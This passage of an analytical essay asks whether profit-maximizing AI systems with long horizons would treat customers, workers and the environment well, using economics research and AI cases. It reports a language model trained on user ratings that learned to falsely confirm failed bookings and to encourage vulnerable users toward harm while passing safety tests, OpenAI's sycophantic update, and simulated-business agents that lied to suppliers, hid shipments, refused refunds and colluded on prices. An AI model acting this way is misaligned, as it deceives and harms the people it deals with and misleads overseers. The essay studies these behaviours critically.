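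The theorems show only that the agent will do something productive in the region, which could include sustainable fishing or fair trade. In the paper's worked example, each region is a row of bits, and burning a bit yields a unit of energy but ruins the bit permanently. The agent therefore burns almost every bit in a region it doesn't care about. But if the region held fish, which reproduce, a patient agent would have a reason to keep some of them, at least until shortly before the final state that determines its utility.

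In the model, an agent's power affects how it treats people, even if its goals and patience stay the same. It is less clear how well this predicts the behaviour of real systems. In a later formal treatment, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) concludes that the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals contains at least some truth but may have limited predictive value.

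### Customers who cannot leave

A company needs to satisfy its customers only enough to stop them leaving, which may not be very much if leaving is expensive. Economists call this expense a switching cost, and *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) surveys its effects.

In their simplest model, two identical suppliers compete for one buyer over two periods, with no discounting. Suppose the buyer is a restaurant, a box of fish costs 7 to supply in each period, and changing suppliers in the second period would cost the restaurant 2. The first supplier can then charge just under 9 in the second period, because its rival can't profitably go below 7. Both suppliers foresee this and compete for the restaurant by cutting the first-period price to 5. The restaurant pays 14 for the two boxes, exactly what they cost to supply, so it loses nothing overall from being locked in.

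Farrell and Klemperer note that the supplier could equally well lower quality instead of raising the price. That result is worse. Suppose a contract fixes the second price at 7, and the supplier switches to fish that costs 1 less but is worth 2 less to the restaurant. The restaurant has no reason to leave, since leaving would also cost it 2. Competition for the restaurant's business can lower the first price by only 1, which is what the supplier will save. The restaurant therefore loses 1 overall that nobody else gains.

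Switching costs can be large. Shum (1999), one of the studies in the survey, estimated that households behaved as if changing breakfast cereal cost them $3.43, more than the price of any brand. Farrell and Klemperer expect such costs to raise prices on balance, though economists disagree. *Re-examining the effects of switching costs* finds that switching costs make markets more competitive unless consumers are much more patient than firms, because firms are far keener to lock customers in than customers are to avoid being locked in.

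On both views, a farsighted optimizer has a strong interest in locking customers in. A customer who can't easily leave is worth more to a company that counts ten years of profit than to one that counts a single year. The patient company will therefore offer a larger discount to win that customer, but it will also spend more on making it hard to leave. For example, it might give restaurants free ordering software that works with no other supplier.

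### Habits that bring customers back

Customers may also return because past use has made them want more. Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, modelled this kind of habit as a stock. If $c$ is a person's current use of a good and $S$ is the stock left by past use, the stock changes at the rate

$$\dot{S} = c - \delta S,$$

where $\delta$ is the rate at which the effects of past use wear off. A person is potentially addicted if using more now leads them to use more later. In the model this happens when

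$$(d + 2\delta)\,a_{cS} > -a_{SS}.$$

The term $a_{cS}$ measures how much past use adds to the appeal of using the good again. For a harmful good, $-a_{SS}$ measures how quickly the harm from each additional unit of the stock increases as the stock grows. The discount rate $d$ is the user's, so people who care little about the future are more prone to harmful addiction. A company with a very farsighted AI system could profit for decades from customers who think only about the present.

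In Becker and Murphy's model, users foresee all this and choose the habit anyway. As *Is Addiction "Rational"?* notes, the model therefore implies that governments should regulate addictive goods only for the harm they do to other people. The same paper found that smokers smoked less when states announced future tax increases. So smokers do look ahead, but people can foresee a habit and still fail to control it.

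Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, measured habit and self-control in an experiment with about 2,000 American adults in 2020. Participants installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. For three weeks, the researchers paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. It was still 19 minutes a day lower than in the control group in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that.

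The later reductions add up to 55 percent of the original reduction. If habits grow in the same way as they shrink, a new feature that gained an extra hour a day for three weeks would gain the equivalent of another 33 minutes a day for three weeks afterwards. A platform with a longer horizon would count this later gain, which a three-week test would miss, and so would have more reason to build the habit.

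To test self-control, the researchers let another randomly chosen group set daily limits on each app, which took effect the next day. Without being paid to, 78 percent set limits that restricted their use and kept those limits through the final weeks. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks, which is hard to explain if they were already using the apps as much as they wanted. Allcott and colleagues then combined the results in a model and estimated that self-control problems, amplified by habit, caused 31 percent of use, or 48 minutes a day.

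The participants were volunteers at the start of the pandemic, and the surveys guided them through setting limits, so the exact share is uncertain. It also varies widely between people. A later policy brief, *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), reports that self-control problems accounted for less than 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent.

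These findings don't show that social media harms its users overall. The brief puts the loss from overuse at about $20 billion a year in the United States, while estimates of a single platform's value range from $50 billion to over $300 billion. Paying people to cut back improved their concentration but had no clear effect on happiness or depression. People apparently wanted most of their use in the experiment. But a platform that maximizes time spent has no reason to reduce the other third, which counts just as much toward its total.

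### Changing what people want

Satisfying customers is cheaper if they come to want what the company already sells. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this by giving each person a cognitive state $\theta$, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions, and which the AI system's actions can change. A recommender system trained on engagement in effect maximizes

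$$R(x_1;\theta_1) + R(x_2;\theta_2) + \dots + R(x_H;\theta_H),$$

where $x_t$ is what happens at step $t$, $H$ is the number of steps that count and $R(x_t;\theta_t)$ is the person's rating of it at that moment, in whatever state of mind they are then.

In the paper's leading example, the system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob's first exposure earns a rating of $-100$, but it turns him into a believer, who rates every later one at $+100$. Over $H$ steps, the total is

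$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100(H-2),$$

so influencing Bob pays at any horizon longer than two steps. At ten steps the gain is 800. A long view makes matters worse here, since the system accepts a loss now in order to have a more easily pleased customer later. Carroll and colleagues show that, under weak conditions, a long enough horizon always creates some incentive to influence people. Shortening the horizon can remove one such incentive but create another.

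Scoring everything by Bob's original preferences would protect him if he started out as a sceptic, but if he started out as a believer, the system would show him conspiracy theories forever. The paper compares eight definitions of serving a person whose preferences change. Each one either rewards some influence that people would object to or is so cautious that the system often does nothing.

Influence isn't always bad, and the mathematics is the same either way. The numbers could also describe a music teacher whose pupil hates the first lesson and loves the rest. If the fishing company ran cookery classes until shoppers preferred a cheaper fish, many shoppers would probably be grateful.

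In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, and found that it learned to influence users in harmful ways. In one setting, the model tried to book trips with a tool that failed. Users disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see the tool, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. In another, it gave therapy to people tempted by drugs, theft or violence, and learned to encourage them to give in.

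When only 2 percent of the simulated users would reward such encouragement, the model learned to identify them from descriptions of their character, encourage them, and give everyone else sensible advice. Extra safety training barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another language model to remove bad conversations from the training data worked better, but in some cases the trained model learned subtler manipulation instead.

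These conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, so the experiment tested a shortsighted objective. A longer-term objective would probably have discouraged the false bookings, because travellers discover at the airport that they have no ticket. It might not have discouraged the bad therapy. The researchers described the vulnerable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and such people may well keep coming back. The model was small and the users were simulated, but within six months OpenAI had a related problem with real users.

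### OpenAI's flattering update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI trains its models on a mix of reward signals, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update's changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery. The automated test results looked good, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers said the model felt slightly off.

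In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's flattery on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. That diagnosis fits the long-run argument, since it treats flattery as a mistake that measuring satisfaction over a longer period would have caught.

Later reporting makes the diagnosis less convincing. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. By the time of the update, the share of people who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure at OpenAI. Four employees said that users in the A/B test preferred the flattering version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it each day. So OpenAI did look at a longer-run measure than clicks or ratings, and the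 flattering version did better on that too.

A test over several months might have shown return visits falling, since users complained loudly within days of the release. But the version OpenAI restored, from late March, doesn't support this idea. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that it was also too sycophantic, yet it stayed the default until August. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the updates of early 2025 had increased the use of ChatGPT. They also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with it, including three who died.

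Those cases can't show how common such harm is, or how much of it the chatbot caused. OpenAI and researchers at MIT had also run a month-long study of 981 people who used ChatGPT daily. On average, the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Lonely or troubled people may use it more, so this is much better evidence that return visits are a poor measure of welfare than that heavy use does harm, for which it is weak evidence. A company that ranked its users by visits would have counted some of the worst off among its greatest successes. The study gave OpenAI's safety researchers the idea of prompting people to take breaks during very long sessions, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company set the idea aside for months.

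OpenAI did change its practices. It said it would test for sycophancy before each release and block a release over a model's behaviour even if A/B tests looked good. In August it made GPT-5 the default. GPT-5 was less validating and pushed back against delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the nonprofit Common Sense Media, found it better than GPT-4o at recognizing mental health problems.

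But in October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and that the company faced unprecedented competition. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year. Some people remained attached to the older model, GPT-4o. When OpenAI prepared to retire it in February 2026, Fortune (2026) estimated that about 100,000 people still used it every day, and many of them protested.

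Most people who returned to ChatGPT probably did so because they found it useful. But return visits don't distinguish someone who comes back for good advice from someone who can't stay away, and measuring them for longer wouldn't necessarily help. Allcott and colleagues' experiment suggests that a better test is to ask people in advance how much they want to use something and then see whether they use it more than that.

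### Making the imitation expensive

The flattering update lasted only a few days, partly because users noticed and objected. Defenders of the long-run argument can therefore reply that imitations cost a company more than they seem to, since people detect them, leave, and ask courts and governments to punish the company. This is true in some cases, but the trust example shows that it depends on people noticing the imitation and objecting to it.

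As with the mislabelled fish, honesty is more profitable if exposure is likely enough. At a discount rate of 5 percent, with a 10 percent chance each year of an exposure that ends the company's sales, real trust is worth 60 and the appearance only $6/0.15 = 40$. But if the AI system can cut the chance of exposure to 2 percent by spending another 1 a year on concealment, the appearance is worth $5/0.07$, or about 71, which is again more than real trust.

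A fine of $F$ on exposure would lower that value to $(5 - 0.02F)/0.07$. Honesty is then more profitable only if the fine is more than 40, which is over thirteen years of honest profit. The better an AI system is at concealment, the larger the fine has to be, and a company can avoid part of a very large fine by going bankrupt. Spending on detection may therefore do more good. If an independent laboratory kept the chance of exposure at 10 percent despite the concealment, honesty would be more profitable without any fine.

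Making it easier to leave also helps, and Farrell and Klemperer favour policies that make rival products compatible. Restaurants would tolerate less decline in quality if a rule let them take their order histories to any supplier. But this protects people only if the harm makes them leave. Some ChatGPT users wanted the more flattering model back, and a rival could attract them by offering a similarly flattering one.

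Courts have begun to make some of these methods more costly. In March 2026, in the first social media addiction case to reach trial, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google had designed their platforms negligently and awarded $6 million in damages. The sum is trivial for either company, but thousands of similar cases are pending, and the same award in a thousand of them would total $6 billion. Allcott and colleagues suggest that governments could also require apps to prompt users to set time limits. In their experiment, 89 percent of the people who could set limits did so, though similar tools on most phones go largely unused.

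Courts and regulators would have a harder time distinguishing features that people would reject in advance from features they simply enjoy, since both increase the time people spend on a platform. Detection is easiest when an outsider can check the attribute directly, as a laboratory can with a fish fillet, and hardest when the only evidence is a customer's opinion that the optimizer has already changed. Once Bob believes the conspiracy theories, he won't complain about them, switch to another service or sue. Someone else would have to compare what he wants now with what he wanted before, and the platform holds most of the data they would need.

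## Attributes with no long-run return

The fishing company may protect its fish, its packers and its label because each of them can bring in money later. The seabirds that drown in its nets never do. Let $\pi_t$ be the company's profit in year $t$, before the cost of protecting an attribute. The attribute has no long-run return if having more of it doesn't raise $\pi_t$ in any year. A longer horizon or a lower discount rate changes only the weights $w_t$ in the total

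$$w_0\pi_0 + w_1\pi_1 + w_2\pi_2 + \dots,$$

and no set of positive weights can turn a gain of zero in every year into a positive one. An attribute whose return is real but always smaller than its cost fares no better.

Having no long-run return is a stricter condition than having a late one. Asbestos can cost an employer money thirty years later, so a patient employer has some reason to prevent the harm. Few attributes have no long-run return at all, because returns can come indirectly.

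### Six candidates

A company seems to get no direct return from a packer's good health after retirement. The packer no longer works there, and as Fang and Gavazza noted, public insurance covers almost all retired Americans. If the company pays a pension for life, a packer who lives longer even costs it money. But younger packers can see what happened to older ones, and may ask for higher wages or look for other work. The company therefore has a reason to prevent serious back injuries that everybody in town knows about, but not a cancer that nobody connects with the plant.

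People too poor to buy fish bring in no revenue today, but some of them will be richer in thirty years, and a very patient company could treat them as future customers. Edmans (2020), in *Company purpose and profit need not be in conflict*, describes another route to profit. A company may develop a drug for a public health crisis without asking whether the patients can pay, and still end up selling it successfully. But these returns come from people who will have money, or whose treatment impresses someone who already does. Better foresight could hurt the rest, since a company that could predict who would stay poor could stop serving them.

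Protecting the seabirds has a small return, because crews lose time untangling them from the nets and some shoppers would pay more for fish with a bird-safe label. Such labels help only species that shoppers have heard of and like, which probably leaves out most seabed worms. Other species matter because the fish eat them, and an AI system that understood the bay well might discover that a few apparently useless species support the catch. Protecting a species has no long-run return if nobody eats it, pays to see it or depends on it.

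The company might also farm salmon. Sick fish grow slowly, so it has a reason to prevent disease, but it maximizes the output of the whole pen rather than the growth of each fish. If 10,000 salmon reach 5 kilograms each, the pen yields 50 tonnes. If 15,000 crowded salmon reach only 4 kilograms each, it yields 60 tonnes. The company gains from crowding if the extra fish are worth more than their feed. Some shoppers will pay for better treatment. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, mention people who buy free-range chicken. But suffering has no effect on profit if it doesn't slow growth enough to matter and no customer will pay to prevent it.

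Privacy is harder to classify. Suppose the company sells restaurants' order histories to a data broker. If the restaurants might find out, privacy becomes part of their trust in the company, and protecting it can be profitable in the same way as honest labels. Privacy has no return only if the restaurants would not detect its loss, for example if other suppliers used the data to charge slightly more and the restaurants blamed inflation.

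People not yet born will buy fish and work in packing plants, so a system with a very long horizon has some reason to want them to prosper. But its share of the benefit is tiny. If the company's profits are a millionth of the world's income and fall in proportion to it, emissions that cost future people $1 million cost the company about $1. Avoiding that loss is technically a return, but saving $2 on fuel would outweigh it. An owner of every company in the world would bear much more of the loss. Hart and Zingales note that shareholders with diversified portfolios have a similar interest in the combined value of many firms, but that managers who served this interest could also exploit the firms' joint monopoly power.

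### The theorem applies again

The theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assumes that every omitted attribute uses up resources and contributes nothing to the proxy. That assumption didn't fit the packers' health, but it fits any attribute that costs money to protect and has no return. If a thirty-year plan includes spending on the seabirds, spending slightly less on them in one year raises that year's profit and leaves profit in every other year unchanged. The most profitable plan therefore keeps the birds at their lower bound throughout.

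A small example shows how this works alongside an attribute that does have a return. In the earlier example of the packing plant, the sustainable profit was $h(12-h)$, where $h$ is the packers' health on a scale from 0 to 10. Suppose this consists of revenue of $12h$, which arrives later, and a cost of $h^2$, which the company pays now. Let $w$, between 0 and 1, be the weight that the AI system gives to later revenue. Let $b$ be the size of the seabird colony, also from 0 to 10, and suppose that safer nets cost 1 for each point of $b$. The system then maximizes

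$$12wh - h^2 - b.$$

The best level of health is $h = 6w$, which rises with patience, while the best colony is $b = 0$ for any $w$.

Suppose people value each point of health at 4 and each point of seabirds at 3, in addition to the company's undiscounted profit. The total value is then $16h - h^2 + 2b$.

| | Packers' health | Seabirds | Profit | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weight on later revenue | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
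| Half weight | 3 | 0 | 27 | 39 |
| Full weight | 6 | 0 | 36 | 60 |
| Best for people | 8 | 10 | 22 | 84 |

Making the optimizer more patient helps the packers a great deal but doesn't help the birds, which account for 20 of the 24 points of value still missing at full weight.

People could even be worse off than before the AI system took over. Suppose that the previous managers kept health at 4 and the colony at 10, perhaps because they liked the birds. Profit was 22 and total value was 68. The farsighted system raises both profit and health, but total value falls to 60. (This depends on how much people care about the birds. If each point were worth less than 2.2 to them, they would gain from the change.)

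An attribute can still stay above its lower bound if protecting it costs the company nothing. Seabirds on an island may survive because the company has no use for the island, at least until it finds one. Others may survive because they feed in a bay that the company keeps stocked for its catch. That protection lasts only while scaring the birds away would cost more than the fish they eat are worth.

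### The debate over what companies are for

Company directors face much the same question as the AI system. Since the 1930s, lawyers and economists have argued over whether directors should serve only shareholders or also other stakeholders (employees, customers, communities and the environment).

In *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function*, Jensen (2001) argued that a company should have a single goal, its total market value, because nobody can maximize in more than one dimension at once. Jensen held that pursuing this goal also maximizes social welfare "in the absence of externalities and monopoly". An externality is a cost or benefit to people outside a transaction. Drowned seabirds are an externality for anyone who cares about them, so Jensen's conclusion doesn't cover cases where seabirds drown.

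The economist Milton Friedman's well-known answer to this problem was to let companies make money and leave governments and individuals to deal with the harm. Hart and Zingales accept this answer for charity, because shareholders can give away their dividends as easily as the company can give away its profits. They reject it when undoing a harm costs more than the company would have spent to avoid it. For example, shareholders who dislike Walmart's sales of high-capacity gun magazines could spend their dividends on campaigns for gun control, but this might achieve less than stopping the sales. Many harmful projects, such as drilling for oil, have no reverse project that shareholders could fund.

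In their model, a company chooses between a clean action and a dirty one that earns more but does damage $D$ to other people. A shareholder who gives that damage a weight of $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, votes for the clean action if

$$\lambda > \frac{\pi_{\text{dirty}} - \pi_{\text{clean}}}{D}.$$

Protecting all the seabirds in the example costs 10 and is worth 30 to people, so a shareholder who gives that benefit a weight above one third would vote for safer nets. A profit maximizer gives it a weight of zero. But if shareholders could restore the same birds for 10, the damage would effectively be only 10, and the company might as well keep the old nets and pay out the money it saved.

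Investors in this model also give the company no financial reason to be clean. They feel responsible only for decisions they take part in, so they pay full price for shares in a dirty company. Hart and Zingales therefore propose that shareholders vote on company policy. Voting would change the company's objective, whereas a longer horizon would only give later profits more weight.

*Does Enlightened Shareholder Value Add Value?* (Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita, 2022) argues that shareholders' interests can conflict with those of other stakeholders even in the long term. For example, an oil project's profits may exceed any cost to the company from damage to its reputation. In a declining industrial region, workers may have so few alternatives that a factory can keep them without sharing its spare cash. Business leaders often deny that there is a conflict, a view the paper calls the "win-win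 illusion". In 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, declared that the interests of all stakeholders are "inseparable in the long term".

Bebchuk and colleagues also examine enlightened shareholder value, a popular compromise that tells directors to consider stakeholders as a means to long-run shareholder value. Britain wrote a version of it into company law in 2006. Bebchuk and colleagues list conditions under which this instruction would change nothing. The most important is that directors are well informed about long-term consequences and take full account of them, since such directors would already treat employees well whenever doing so was profitable. Real directors may not meet these conditions, but the ideal optimizer in the long-run argument meets them by definition, so telling it to value the packers for the sake of profit would not change its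 decisions.

### What leaders asked for when they sold their companies

More than thirty American states have passed constituency statutes, which allow directors to consider stakeholders' interests when deciding whether to sell a company. In *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain*, Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita (2021) studied how directors used this freedom. They read the documents for 110 sales to private equity firms between 2000 and 2019, all involving companies incorporated in 17 of these states.

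The leaders usually bargained hard, but stakeholders got far less from the sales than shareholders and executives did. The median sale took almost six months from first contact to signing, and the price improved during negotiations in 78 percent of cases. Shareholders received an average of 30 percent more than the earlier share price. Executives collected an average of $24 million per sale in compensation (median $8 million), on top of the gains on their own shares.

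| Protection in the sale agreement | Share of sales |
|---|---|
| Limits on firing employees | 3% |
| Pay and benefits maintained for a transition period, usually about a year | 68% |
| Pledge to keep the headquarters where it was | 8% |
| Pledge to continue local investment or giving | 4% |
| Any protection for customers | 1% |
| Any protection for suppliers, creditors or the environment | 0% |

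Even these promises were weak. In 94 percent of the sales, the agreement expressly denied employees and other outsiders the right to enforce it. The only protection for customers was a promise to respect one company's existing privacy policy. New York's statute mentions retired employees, but none of the nine sales under it secured anything for them.

Directors might also have protected stakeholders by refusing harmful offers, and a study of completed sales would miss those refusals. Bebchuk and colleagues reply that directors who cared about stakeholders would often have accepted such offers with protections attached, but those protections hardly ever appear.

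The study is strong evidence about leaders who are about to give up control, but weaker evidence about leaders who expect to stay for decades. A sale is like the end date in an AI system's objective, because many of the leaders would gain nothing from how the company treated people afterwards. A missing clause doesn't mean that employees suffered. In the research on buyouts discussed earlier, injuries fell after private equity firms bought publicly traded companies, and a buyer who profits from safer workplaces doesn't need a contract requiring them. The missing clauses matter most for groups whose welfare doesn't add to the buyer's profits.

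### Caring for its own sake

In *Stakeholder Capitalism*, slides for a debate with Bebchuk, Edmans argues against valuing stakeholders only as a means to profit. A company can estimate how many goods a new factory will produce, but it can't calculate how much productivity will rise if it improves working conditions. If it insists on a calculation before every investment, it will invest too little. Edmans therefore recommends making stakeholders' welfare the goal and treating profit as a by-product. In Edmans's own research, companies with highly satisfied employees outperformed their peers on the stock market by 2.3 to 3.8 percent a year over 28 years.

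This is a good argument for managers who can't foresee the return on a rest day, but it weakens as forecasting improves. An AI system that could estimate the return accurately would provide the profitable rest days without caring about anyone.

The evidence also concerns employees, whose welfare often does raise profits. According to Edmans, companies that do well on every social and environmental measure don't beat the market, but companies that do well only on the measures material to their business, and scale back on the rest, do. If that pattern is causal, investors gain when a company spends nothing on issues immaterial to its business, such as protecting seabirds.

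In *Shareholderism versus Stakeholderism*, the management scholar Colin Mayer (2020) considers the rule of maximizing shareholder value unacceptable because it would require directors to reject a policy that greatly benefits employees, communities or the environment if one without those benefits earned a dollar more. He says that Bebchuk and Tallarita merely describe the present system when they should ask what could replace it.

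Few human directors would give up so much for a dollar. Mayer complains that shareholder primacy makes directors "automatons", but an AI system that maximized profit would actually choose the extra dollar. Mayer wants companies to adopt purposes beyond profit. This should be easier in one respect with an AI system, because its developers can write those purposes into its objective. But corporate leaders would probably decide what to ask the developers for, and those leaders would have the same incentives as the ones who sold the 110 companies.

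### Returns that the law creates

A government can make protecting the seabirds profitable by taxing the company for their deaths. Suppose the tax is 3 for every point by which the colony falls short of 10. Without safer nets the company would owe 30 a year, so it pays 10 for the nets. Because the tax is due every year, it works even if the AI system cares only about the present. It also helps restore Jensen's condition, since the company now pays for the harm it does.

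Tradable permits work similarly, except that the government fixes the total number of deaths and lets companies buy and sell the right to cause them. If a permit for one dead bird sells for $50, and nets that spare 80 birds a year cost $3,000, the company can sell 80 permits for $4,000 and keep the difference.

Liability makes a company pay only after the harm has happened, so whether it deters the company again depends on how patient the company is, as it did with asbestos. Somebody also has to sue, which seabirds and unborn people can't do themselves. Restaurants that never learn the company sold their data won't know they have a claim.

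None of these rules works unless somebody measures the harm, and a proxy often omits an attribute because it is hard to measure. If the tax covers only the deaths that inspectors record, a crew saves as much tax by throwing dead birds overboard as by sparing live ones. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests, and Edmans cites an estimate that about 1,200 Europeans may have died as a result.

Foresight can make a company act before a law exists. Bebchuk and colleagues note that many shareholder proposals on climate change appeal to "regulatory risk", the danger that future restrictions will reduce the value of a company's assets. Similarly, a fishing company that expects a seabird tax might buy safer nets when its old ones wear out, but it might also try to stop the tax from passing.

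The tax makes the company spend 10 a year on nets that it wouldn't otherwise buy, so permanent repeal would be worth $10/d$ to it, where $d$ is the discount rate. That is about 67 at 15 percent and 200 at 5 percent. A lobbying campaign that costs 30 and has a one in five chance of success would have an expected gain of about 13 at the higher rate, which is less than its cost, and 40 at the lower rate, which is more. The low discount rate that leads the company to protect the fish can therefore also lead it to lobby harder against rules that protect the birds.

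Repeal would cost people who care about the birds 30 a year, three times what the company would gain. But if that loss were spread over 100,000 people, few of them would have much reason to fight the campaign. Companies can also resist regulation without lobbying. Bebchuk and colleagues warn that talk of enlightened shareholder value may persuade the public that business will look after stakeholders voluntarily, and so delay laws that would really protect them.

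Zingales (2019), in slides titled *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* and based on his work with Hart, asks whether the investor Carl Icahn should refrain from lobbying even if doing so reduces value. An AI system that maximizes profit would have no reason to refrain unless its owners or the law forbade it to lobby.

The seabird rules might still have some defenders in the fishing industry. A company with spare permits to sell would lose money if the government issued more, and one that had already bought safer nets might welcome a tax its rivals still had to pay.

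## AI agents running simulated businesses

The fishing company's AI system is imaginary, so its choices were calculated. Real AI agents have run simulated shops under instructions to maximize profit. Their emails and reasoning show how they treat customers, suppliers and rivals, whose interests the instructions don't mention.

The most detailed results come from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by putting them in charge of businesses. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for one year. The agent finds wholesalers, negotiates with them by email, sets prices and restocks the machine. The agent pays $2 a day for the location, and the run ends early if it misses the fee for more than ten days in a row. Suppliers may overcharge it or go out of business, and unhappy customers can demand refunds.

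Under the agent's instructions, only its bank balance at the end of the year counts, and "Unrealized potential profits do not count". The objective therefore covers exactly one year, with no discounting. Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) also quotes an instruction to do "whatever it takes", so an agent that cheats may partly be following instructions.

In a second version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and compete for the same customers. They can see one another's prices, send emails and trade goods, but each agent has its own score.

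### Whether a refund earns anything back

According to the long-run argument, a profit-maximizing agent will pay refunds if satisfied customers buy more later, but in this simulation they probably don't. Andon Labs lists the day of the week, the season, the weather and the price as factors in sales, but not how the agent treated earlier customers. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that during its run Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 recalled from a paper about the test that each product has a price sensitivity, a reference price and a base level of sales. The model therefore seems to have learned the sales formula, and none of those three values depends on reputation.

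Unless the simulation has some unlisted effect, refusing a refund doesn't reduce the agent's later profits. The first premise of the argument then fails, and even a perfectly patient profit maximizer would refuse every refund. Whether an agent pays refunds therefore doesn't show whether it is farsighted.

However, agents may believe otherwise. Claude Fable 5, an earlier version of the same model, skipped one refund because it believed too little time remained for damage to its reputation to matter. Suppose an agent cares only about its balance and believes that a $3.50 refund would keep a customer who brings in $1 of profit a week. It would pay such refunds for about eleven months, then stop three and a half weeks before the end of the year.

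The two models with the clearest records, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, each received hundreds of refund requests for faulty items. Opus 4.7 paid none of them and GPT-5.5 paid them all. GPT-5.5's record is hard to explain as a long-run calculation, because a refund in the last week of the simulation could hardly bring in later sales, even if customers remembered it. More likely, the model had learned in training that customers should get their money back for faulty items. Opus 4.7 may have worked out that refunds earn nothing, or it may never have considered whether they do.

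The table compares refunds with the average final balance of agents that ran a machine alone.

| Model | Refunds to customers | Average final balance |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | $8.54 over six runs | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | $10,937 |
| Grok 4.7 | Refused most | $10,537 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $655 over six runs | $9,619 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Refused requests | $9,235 |
| GPT-5.5 | Paid all requests | $7,524 |

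Models that refuse refunds mostly finish with more money, but refunds are too small to be the main reason. Opus 5 gained at most about $424 a run by treating customers badly in this way, less than 4 percent of its average balance. It finished more than $1,500 ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. Andon Labs attributes the best results to steady work throughout the year and good purchase prices.

A better test of patience would include customers who remember how they were treated. CoffeeBench, another simulated business, has lasting customer loyalty, so treating customers well can benefit the business later. An agent given a revenue target could also score higher by making circular trades, in which companies sell to one another in a loop and each records more revenue. The models refused to make these trades. Since the trades would have raised their scores, the refusal looks more like a trained norm than a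 calculation, unless the models expected to be caught.

### Lies to suppliers

A reputation for honesty could in principle be worth more with suppliers than with customers, because agents depend on their suppliers for months. But a supplier can't easily check a false claim about a rival supplier's price, and if the claim wins a lower price, the agent saves money on the first order.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes several such lies. Because models often misremember prices, Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from or the model's reasoning shows it made the number up.

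In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00, a price it had asked for and been refused. The new supplier matched the false price. In another run, the model took about 21% off the prices it had really paid and presented the results as the prices of a distributor that had just closed, a claim the new supplier would have had trouble checking.

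OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers, kept goods it had never paid for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. xAI's Grok 4.7 made a policy of hiding duplicate shipments and wrote it in its notes. This took some foresight, but the agent used it to repeat a small theft.

GPT-6 Astra, the most profitable model, averaged $15,515 and never lied. It behaved better than GPT-6 Sol, which averaged $14,428. Astra's result shows that an agent can reach the top score without lying, but not that honesty caused its higher average, since the two models differ in many other ways.

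Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 showed little of the deception of earlier versions but also earned less. Claude Fable 5 later used some of the old tactics again but still earned less than Opus 4.7.

All these models had the same objective and one-year horizon, so those can't explain why one lied and another didn't. Differences in ability might explain some of it, because a better negotiator has less need to lie. Differences in what the companies trained their models to do seem a more natural explanation, especially when a model's behavior changes sharply from one version to the next.

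### When patience keeps prices high

In the shared bay, patient companies that could see one another's catches were able to protect the fish by threatening to punish any company that took too many. Sellers can use the same kind of threat to keep prices high, in which case their patience harms customers.

*Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes an Arena game between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. All three bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, the others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus 5 matched the new price, Sol complained to the simulated management, which never intervened during the game, and asked it to fine or disqualify Opus 5.

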